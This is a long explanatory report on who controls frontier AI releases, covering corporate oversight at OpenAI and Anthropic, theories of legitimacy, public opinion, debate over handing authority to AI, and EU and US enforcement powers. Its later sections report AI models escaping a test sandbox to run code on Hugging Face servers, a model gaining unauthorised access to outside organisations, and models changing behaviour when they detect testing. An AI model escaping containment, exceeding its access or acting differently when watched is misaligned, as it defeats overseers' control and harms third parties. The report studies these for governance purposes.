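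Outsiders also do not know what counts as a safety and security decision. Kolter described a broad remit to O'Brien, from weapons of mass destruction to the effects of chatbots on mental health. But the committee's powers rest on a September 2024 board resolution and a contract with the company, and OpenAI has published neither. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract. The public cannot tell whether the committee could reject, for example, a military contract or a feature that makes users emotionally dependent on a chatbot. If management can call such a decision commercial, the approval right and the mission-only rule may not apply to it.

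OpenAI must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which could settle some of these questions. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had not yet published one. It asked the company to disclose when the committee had used its powers, what staff the committee had and how it learned of safety incidents. The restructuring's first anniversary passed on 28 October 2026, and no such report was easy to find in early December, though one may exist.

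### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board once used a much greater power, that of dismissing the chief executive, but could not make the decision last. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had a clear legal right to do this. At the time, investors in OpenAI's business could not vote on its members, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat.

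Investors and staff had other ways to resist. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Reuters reported that some investors were considering a lawsuit. Altman was chief executive again within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

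The board could remove the chief executive, but it could not run the company without its engineers or Microsoft's money and computers. It also gave staff little explanation, and many employees expected to profit from a planned sale of their shares. The episode does not prove that employees will always resist a decision made for safety. They would have much less to object to if a committee delayed one model by a month, gave its reasons and left management in place. But a long halt before a stock market listing could provoke the same opposition.

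### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to solve a similar problem through its shares. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. The number it can elect has grown over time to a majority. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

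The trust's majority on the board can be smaller in practice than on paper. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats in October 2026. The trust fills four of them, ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected one director. But one of the trust's seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, breaks ties, so he would have decided the matter if the board had split along these lines over a release.

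Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, sets out a new structure. As Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes, it creates five classes of common stock, of which only one is for sale. Four of the classes carry votes:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
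| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the authorised directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |

The founders will thus control most shareholder votes, while the trust will keep its majority of board seats. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. On this reading, the trust will govern the company only once enough founders have left. Anthropic's employees would also have a formal role in overruling the trust, which OpenAI's employees lacked when their opposition defeated the board in 2023.

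Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, Fortune (2026) reported in June. According to loops, the company's certificate of incorporation does not contain this power, so it is presumably in the trust agreement, which is not public. The lack of disclosure matters because a trustee's independence depends partly on who can abolish the trust and how easily.

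The trust does not routinely review each model, as OpenAI's committee appears to. Anthropic describes the trust's role as selecting directors and advising the board and management. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) adds that trustees receive advance notice of certain important board actions. If management launched a model over the trust's objections, the trust's main remedy would be to replace directors, who could then replace the chief executive. That possibility might deter management from ignoring the trust, but replacing directors would be a slow way to stop a launch planned for the following week.

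Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to approve releases together. The two could also propose changes to the policy, which the board approved after consulting the trust. The officer has far more technical information than a trustee, but works for the company whose plans they examine. GovAI reports that under version 3 some marginal-risk decisions need the trust's approval, which gives it something closer to a veto, but only over those decisions.

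### Who decided Anthropic's training delay?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

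The announcement shows that an AI company can hold back its own work at some commercial cost. It went further than Mowshowitz had expected a month earlier, when he concluded from the share filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. But the training delay may have little effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

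Amodei's announcement does not show who decided on the delay, because a chief executive would normally announce it whether management, the board or the trust had insisted on it. If management chose to wait, the delay is evidence of its priorities, which a different management might not share. Only a case in which management wanted to continue and had to stop would show that the board or the trust can restrain the company.

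### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) describes as a traditional for-profit corporation. Benzinga reports that Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes at Meta and that Elon Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX. Companies like these can still give a safety committee the right to stop a release, and the committee may have real influence while its decisions suit the people in control. But at Meta, a committee that blocked a release Zuckerberg wanted would still depend on him, because he can outvote all other shareholders combined in electing the board.

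Lévesque compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic and argues that their different structures matter less than they seem to, because all three settle conflicts in favour of financial interests. Training frontier models requires so much capital that none of the companies can disregard investors for long. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic each had some cost, which is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, that the companies always put financial interests first. A weaker version could still be true, because a company can accept a short delay and still give way to investors when the stakes are higher.

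The table compares the formal arrangements. "Not established" means that a body with a binding veto may exist but its powers remain unconfirmed.

| Company | Who can block a release | Who can dismiss the blocker | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Management, the company's board, and the Safety and Security Committee | For the committee, the Foundation's board, of which it is part | The memorandum and the company's charter, but not the committee's contract or the resolution defining its powers |
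| Anthropic | Management and the board, and the trust when the safety framework requires its approval | For directors, the shareholders or trust that elected them. For the trust, reportedly a supermajority of investors before the listing, and founders with employees after it | The share structure and safety framework, but not the trust agreement |
| Google DeepMind | Management. A separate safety veto is not established | Alphabet's management and board | Alphabet's company filings and a safety framework |
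| Meta | Management. A separate safety veto is not established | Management and the board, which Zuckerberg's votes control | Meta's company filings and a safety framework |
| SpaceX's AI division | Management. A separate safety veto is not established | SpaceX's management and board, over which Musk has significant voting power | SpaceX's company filings and a safety framework |

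## Who has the right to decide what AI risks the public bears?

A safety committee with real power can still lack the right to use it. Suppose the safety team at the company whose model can attack networks estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will help someone shut down a hospital in its first year. The company's framework allows releases with a risk below 1 in 500, so the committee approves this one. Even if the estimate is accurate and most people would have accepted the threshold, nobody asked hospital patients, who bear the risk whether or not they use the model.

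Whether the company decides well is separate from whether it has the right to decide. Better testing could show that the true risk is 1 in 300, but it can't show that a risk of 1 in 500 is acceptable, because that depends on how much the model's benefits matter, who receives them and who gets hurt.

Most of the people exposed to AI risks do not manage them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds, letting them revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsibility for addressing them. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch leads to misaligned incentives.

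Companies have no agreed risk threshold to adopt. The 2024 AI Seoul Summit set the goal of defining the point at which frontier AI risks become severe, with input from companies, academics and civil society. But according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), nobody has yet published a universally accepted set of thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the definition of acceptable risk as unsolved and includes affected members of the public among those who should work on it.

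### Consent and democratic authorisation

Consent can make it permissible to expose someone to danger. A volunteer who joins a drug trial after hearing the risks gives the researchers a right they would otherwise lack. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, objects that AI companies are deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent.

But requiring everyone's consent would rule out almost everything. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and one refusal could block a power station. Buchanan and Keohane similarly object that requiring every state's consent to an international institution would give tyrannies a veto. They also doubt the value of consent when refusing would seriously harm the party asked. A weak state can stay out of the World Trade Organization, but only with serious damage to its economy. An employee who must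 use an AI tool at work has about as little choice in accepting its terms, and the hospital's patients have not accepted any terms.

Democratic authorisation replaces individual agreement with a collective decision. Pedestrians don't consent to each passing car, but they can vote for the government that sets the speed limit and later vote it out. A legislature could set an AI risk threshold itself, appoint a regulator to do so, or let companies choose within limits. California's SB 53 comes close to the last option, since large developers mostly write their own safety frameworks. A company could therefore argue that elected representatives have let it choose. That argument has some force for Californians, but much less for a hospital patient in Kenya, who can't vote in California.

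Buchanan and Keohane also point out that officials make many decisions voters never consider, and that each further step of delegation dilutes voters' influence, until it may exist only in name. A majority can also use democratic procedures to persecute a minority, so authorisation cannot excuse every risk a government might impose.

### Good results

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority's legitimacy depends on how well it serves the people under it. On this "service conception", an authority is legitimate for someone if following its directions would help them act on the reasons that already apply to them better than relying on their own judgement would. For example, people who don't want to poison their families have good reason to obey a food safety agency that knows more about toxic mushrooms than they do.

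The service conception fits some of what an AI developer tells its users, such as a warning not to give a system access to their bank accounts, but it fits the release decision poorly. The company makes that decision itself and the hospital's patients live with the result, so the company isn't helping them act on their own reasons. Raz also held that some matters are more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. An expert might choose a better spouse for someone than that person would, but that doesn't give the expert the right to choose. How much danger a society accepts in return for faster progress may be one of these matters.

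### Fair procedure and the duty to explain

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) argues that good results are not normally enough to justify power over others. An important enough goal could excuse unauthorised power if there were no less objectionable way to reach it, but some objection would remain. In general, people with power must also use it properly and have the right to use it. Using it properly involves limits on what they may do, clear public rules that they apply consistently, and some means for others to challenge and replace them. The right to govern, in Lazar's view, comes from democratic authorisation. Even a wise and benign dictator lacks that right, because the dictator's subjects are not equals and cannot shape the terms of their shared life.

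Lazar concludes that anyone who governs through computer systems owes the whole political community an explanation. Authority depends partly on people being able to find out who holds it. Suppose a town secretly picks 100 residents at random to be litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. A stranger claims to be one of them and orders you to pick up some litter. You cannot check the claim, so the order gives you no reason to obey, even if the stranger is telling the truth.

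The explanation has to let a reasonably competent citizen work out which rules the system applied, what evidence it used and who authorised it, but it need not cover every calculation inside an AI model. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system averaged people's incomes in a way the law did not allow, then sent thousands of them demands to repay welfare benefits. Once the averaging rule became public, people could see the problem without advanced mathematics.

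Most patients would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain better, so a critic might reply that accuracy matters more than explanation. Lazar answers that researchers can test the treatment in trials, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. These conditions are much weaker for a frontier model, because no trial can measure the rate of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the company gains from a release that may harm others.

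Lazar's argument is about governing, which means setting and enforcing the rules of an institution. An AI company governs when it decides which requests its chatbot will refuse. Releasing a risky model is more like building a dam above a town, so the argument applies only by extension. The power is still one-sided, because the people living below the dam cannot put its owner at similar risk.

### A lower bar for international institutions

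Buchanan and Keohane propose a less demanding standard of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. There is no world electorate to authorise these bodies, and people disagree deeply about what justice requires. If only fully just institutions had the right to rule, people could not rely on the flawed institutions they need to make progress.

Buchanan and Keohane's standard has three main criteria. An institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all by violating the least controversial human rights, such as physical security. It must provide benefits that the feasible alternatives would not. It must also have integrity, meaning that its conduct broadly matches its stated procedures and goals. They also normally require the continuing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. Because nobody can be sure at the start what the institution's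 goals should be, they want outsiders to be able to question those goals and press the institution to revise them.

The integrity criterion, applied loosely, is a useful minimum standard for an AI company. A company that raised its risk threshold from 1 in 500 to 1 in 200 when a profitable model came close to the limit would fail it, even if 1 in 200 were defensible. But a company that kept to its threshold would still have chosen that threshold alone.

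### Four candidates for the decision

A company's board knows more about the model than any outsider and can act within days. Shareholders have agreed to its authority, and company law allows it to manage the business. None of this means the hospital's patients have agreed. The special structures at OpenAI and Anthropic make their overseers less dependent on profit, but do not make them representatives of the public. Anthropic's trustees, for example, elect their own successors. OpenAI's safety committee has a slightly better democratic claim, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware, both elected officials, negotiated its powers.

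A private auditor can apply published criteria consistently and give the public reasons to believe or doubt a company, provided that conflicts of interest do not bias its judgement. It can report, for example, that a model's risk is 1 in 300 and so exceeds the company's limit. But it has no more right than the company to decide that the limit should be 1 in 500, because the public elected neither of them.

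A national regulator has the best claim to democratic authorisation within its own borders, and it can hold hearings and allow appeals. But it has only the powers its legislature gives it, and many regulators lack expertise. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

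Established companies may also capture a regulator, so that it protects them from competitors instead of protecting the public. To prevent this, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an early-warning system for the industry, suggests cooling-off periods, panels with varied membership and in-house technical staff. It also recommends expiry dates and limits on the use of data, in case the state abuses the information it collects.

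The main advantage of an international body over a national regulator is that it could represent people in countries that share the risk but have no frontier developers. A model released in San Francisco can disable a hospital in Nairobi. But voters would have even less influence over the body's officials than over their own civil servants. Buchanan and Keohane warn that relying on the consent of democratic states, which tend to be richer, could work against the world's poorest people. No international body can currently veto a frontier release, so these advantages remain hypothetical.

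These weaknesses are a reason to divide the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues favour a polycentric arrangement, in which several partly independent bodies each have their own means of influence and watch one another. In the hospital example, a legislature could set the limit, the company could estimate the risk, an auditor could check the estimate, and a court could hear complaints. This would use the company's knowledge without letting the company choose how much danger other people face.

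### Should the experts decide?

Supporters of company authority point out that developers understand their models best, and that the technology changes faster than legislation. A regulator working from last year's evidence might ban something harmless and miss something dangerous. If a medical model would save 1,000 lives a month, delaying it for a three-month review would also lead to 3,000 preventable deaths, and few voters would ever hear about them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to what people want after they want it.

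Responding to harm after it happens works well when a society can repair the damage. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* recommends testing before deployment, with thresholds set in advance. Democratic control doesn't require voters to read the test results. Democracies let central banks set interest rates and medical agencies approve drugs, but legislatures set these experts' goals and can revoke their authority.

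Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as usual. A catastrophe means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These figures are averages of personal judgements and may be badly wrong, but someone who wants society to defer to experts can hardly dismiss them.

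Expert and democratic oversight share a deeper problem. Rost argues that oversight requires an overseer who can independently evaluate what they oversee. Disclosure would be enough for a simple tool such as COMPAS. But recent frontier models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so even full access to a model's parameters and training records does not solve the problem.

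Rost expects this to damage legitimacy more than the ability to intervene, because people must follow the reasons for a decision to judge whether they are good, but can shut a system down without understanding it. A comparison of six arrangements was consistent with this pattern, but the most capable systems in the sample also had the weakest institutions, so Rost cannot tell whether capability or weak institutions caused the strain.

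If Rost is right, companies also have a weaker claim to authority, because a developer that cannot predict how its own model will behave after release has less of the special knowledge that was supposed to justify letting it decide. The case for a rule that blocks release until someone produces adequate evidence would be weakened less, because the rule does not assume that anyone already understands the model.

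### What the public wants

Americans want more oversight but do not agree on who should provide it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults, in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly. Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, but 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. In the same month, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

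Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI:

| Entity | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation | 21% |
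| None of those listed | 17% |

The figures measure sociological legitimacy, and AI companies score badly on it. Independent experts are the most popular choice, but that does not show they have a right to rule. Nobody has elected them, although a legislature could appoint them and give them a mandate.

### Public input into model rules

Some companies have asked the public how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged possible chatbot answers to sensitive questions. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 questions and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

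The participants agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality.

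The exercise therefore changed the rules, but OpenAI selected the questions, had the final word on the answers, and did not check the final proposals with the participants. Participants also had to be able to read English. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with so many automated parts may not provide enough legitimacy. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* nevertheless presents such methods as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

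Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic later added one on disability rights to the rules for its Claude models. Neither company asked participants how much risk of catastrophe they would accept, or whether to release a model at all.

A citizens' assembly can take on larger questions, because its members hear evidence and debate it before they answer. Organisers choose them by lottery so that they resemble the wider population. Belgium convened 60 people in 2024 to discuss the European Union's approach to AI, but their recommendations were not binding. An assembly can have more effect when a legislature acts on its advice. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in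 a 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI risk could likewise propose a threshold for elected representatives or voters to authorise.

### Should AI systems hold decision-making power?

In November 2026, leaders of the main AI companies argued about whether to give authority to AI itself. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, they think that if AI had proved better than people at curing diseases and averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, to keep humans in charge. Supporters draw an analogy with self-driving cars, saying it would be sensible for people to drive less if statistics showed the cars were safer.

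Mills also cited remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, although he has also said they will want to stay in charge of many things even if they decide less well than AI.

Amodei responded the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He also thought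 people might need to limit how autonomously AI builds its successors. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report, and Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives had already publicly supported human control. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI also called a gradual handover a terrible idea. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without substantially changing what they build. Castro observes that Altman's and Amodei's stated positions are similar.

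Ball rejects what he calls the industry's "silent consensus" that AI will end up running companies and governments. He thinks people share this belief because it seems inevitable, whether or not they like it (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He argues that AI has displaced people more slowly than believers would have predicted, but concedes that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies begin to outcompete human ones. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who expected an AI to end up ruling humanity, but did not prefer that outcome. Like the accounts of the anonymous sources in Mills's report, this quote is evidence that the view exists, but not of how many people hold it.

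The argument from results faces the same objection as Lazar's benign dictator. Crash statistics can justify letting software drive a car, but they don't give it the right to decide how many road deaths a society should tolerate. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task fits that case well, but it is less clear for an AI that allocates scarce hospital beds. The AI would be completing a task, but if it also chose the rule for who gets a bed, it would be governing by Lazar's definition.

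Administrative law offers a possible compromise. In the United States, Congress can delegate decisions to an agency if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) suggests that AI companies could similarly let an AI set the thresholds that trigger a full risk evaluation, as long as it receives clear guidance and follows required procedures. People would still need to check that the AI had followed the guidance, which would become harder as it became more capable than its overseers.

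People could also lose control without choosing to hand it over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human work and thinking in the economy, culture and government, voting and consumer choice may gradually lose their influence. A law against government by AI might not prevent this, because each replacement could look like just another task handed to a machine that does it better.

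## What can governments order AI developers to do?

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide how much AI risk the public should bear, but it needs legal powers to enforce its decision. These powers may let officials demand information, inspect a model, require a change, block or withdraw the model, or fine its developer. The European Union has held all five powers over developers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that rely mainly on disclosure and penalties. The United States has no comparable federal law, although members of Congress have made three proposals.

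### From information request to market ban in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Developers of the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risks", have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control.

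These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that time, it could only request access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes a Commission spokesperson who could promise only to secure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began.

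If the company whose model can attack computer networks sold it in the EU, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, would probably begin by requesting information. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand the company's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance, and set a deadline for the response.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or bring in independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its scientific advisers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators examine the source code, the computers that host the model and its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). They may receive every level of access that the company gives its own employees.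 The Commission can also make the company switch off logs of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to learn what they are looking for.

If the evaluation raises serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce it. The Commission can also request that the company restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that does not comply with these requests. The company may instead offer its own commitments, such as better filters against misuse, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case. If the company later breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

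In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It must have preliminary evidence that the company has broken the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. The Act does not require companies to get the Commission's approval before a release, so the Commission can stop one only if it learns of the danger in time. A ban would also cover only the EU market, so a criminal elsewhere could still use the model to attack a hospital in Paris.

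Article 101 sets the maximum fine at €15 million or, for companies with a worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. The same maximum applies to withholding information, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. If those penalties were much smaller, a company that had committed a serious breach might prefer to pay them and withhold the evidence. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

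### Does the AI Act cover models that stay inside a company?

The AI Act resembles product-safety law, which usually applies once a company puts a product on the market. But a model can cause damage before then. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) points out that OpenAI's report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the Act exempts models they never release.

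The main argument against coverage is the Act's wording. *Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. It also excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not apply to testing, and that it would be a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)).

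The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for some models that companies build into their own systems and use internally. Such a model does not count as placed on the market if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if it does not affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk do not qualify. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a law firm's guide, advises that the Act generally does not cover internal models, but it lists only the conditions about products and rights. That advice may suit a bank with a modest model of its own, but it omits the exclusion for systemic risk, which is the condition most relevant to a frontier developer.

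A powerful internal model that loses the exception may still fall outside the Act. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, calls the question open and identifies at least four readings of the Act that could support coverage. One relies on a developer making a system available for its own use in the EU, so it would probably not cover a system the developer used only in San Francisco.

The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers' duties run "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. An anonymous official gave Euronews a narrower view. According to Bot Mutiny, the official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The official argued that this had happened at Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU.

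The lifecycle argument is most convincing for a model that the company later sells, because safeguards built during training can protect future users. It is weaker for a model that the company never releases, because the testing exemption makes no express exception for accidents. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission, but that phrase fits a planned trial better than an escape.

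If the Commission loses this argument, a developer could keep its most dangerous models outside the Act by not releasing them. If it wins, a laboratory anywhere in the world might come under EU law because of an accident during research. California's SB 53 avoids part of the dispute by explicitly covering internal use.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission has so far used only its power to demand information. It was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, according to Foo in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and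 sent formal requests, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission's requests to developers of advanced models cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and had not found that either company broke the law. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

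Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI's own account describes events that the Commission could investigate. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed that models were reaching the internet from a closed test environment. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised another alert, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue. The models later ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

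A market ban would not have prevented this, because the main model involved was not on sale, but a requirement to isolate models during hacking tests might have. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify what safeguards they could require, which might include limits on internet access until a company has fixed a safety problem. Pandit also warned that a company facing a ban could say it had shut down the offending model and was using a different one.

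### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same revenue threshold of $500 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers, who will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation in New York can cost a developer up to $1 million.

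A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The table compares the state laws with the EU's powers.

| Power | EU AI Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | The Commission can ask for anything it needs to assess compliance | Developers must publish frameworks and report certain incidents |
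| Inspect | The AI Office can evaluate models and demand access to code and weights | Illinois requires independent audits from 2028 |
| Require a change | The Commission can request safeguards and fine a company that refuses | California can seek penalties if a large developer breaks its own framework |
| Block or withdraw | The Commission can do both within the EU market | No approval step before release and no agency power to withdraw a model |
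| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation in California, and for a first violation in New York |

Of these laws, only the AI Act gives a public authority its own power to stop a release. California can penalise a developer that releases a model in breach of its own framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework first. The developer must then publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but the law does not let the state reject the change.

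### Three proposals before Congress

The White House Accord, which six large companies have accepted, is voluntary, so binding federal powers would need new legislation. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had made by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

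Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the regulator this blocking power without setting binding federal safety standards. This could help the regulator respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But a developer would have little way of knowing in advance what would make its model too dangerous, and might challenge a ban as arbitrary.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could delay a model capable of attacking networks while waiting for better evidence, without first proving that the model was dangerous.

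The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Such limits could affect decisions long before release, such as whether to begin a larger training run. The draft would also make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, they would not apply until mid-2028.

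### Investigations under existing law

US authorities can also use laws that predate frontier AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic legally binding demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised by Bot Mutiny.

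The FTC can do more than request documents if it shows that a company treated consumers unfairly or deceived them. In a 2021 settlement, it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models built from users' photos. But consumer law is not well suited to a model's escape during testing, because the victims may not be the developer's customers and the developer may have made no promises to them.

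Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press reports in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that they accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

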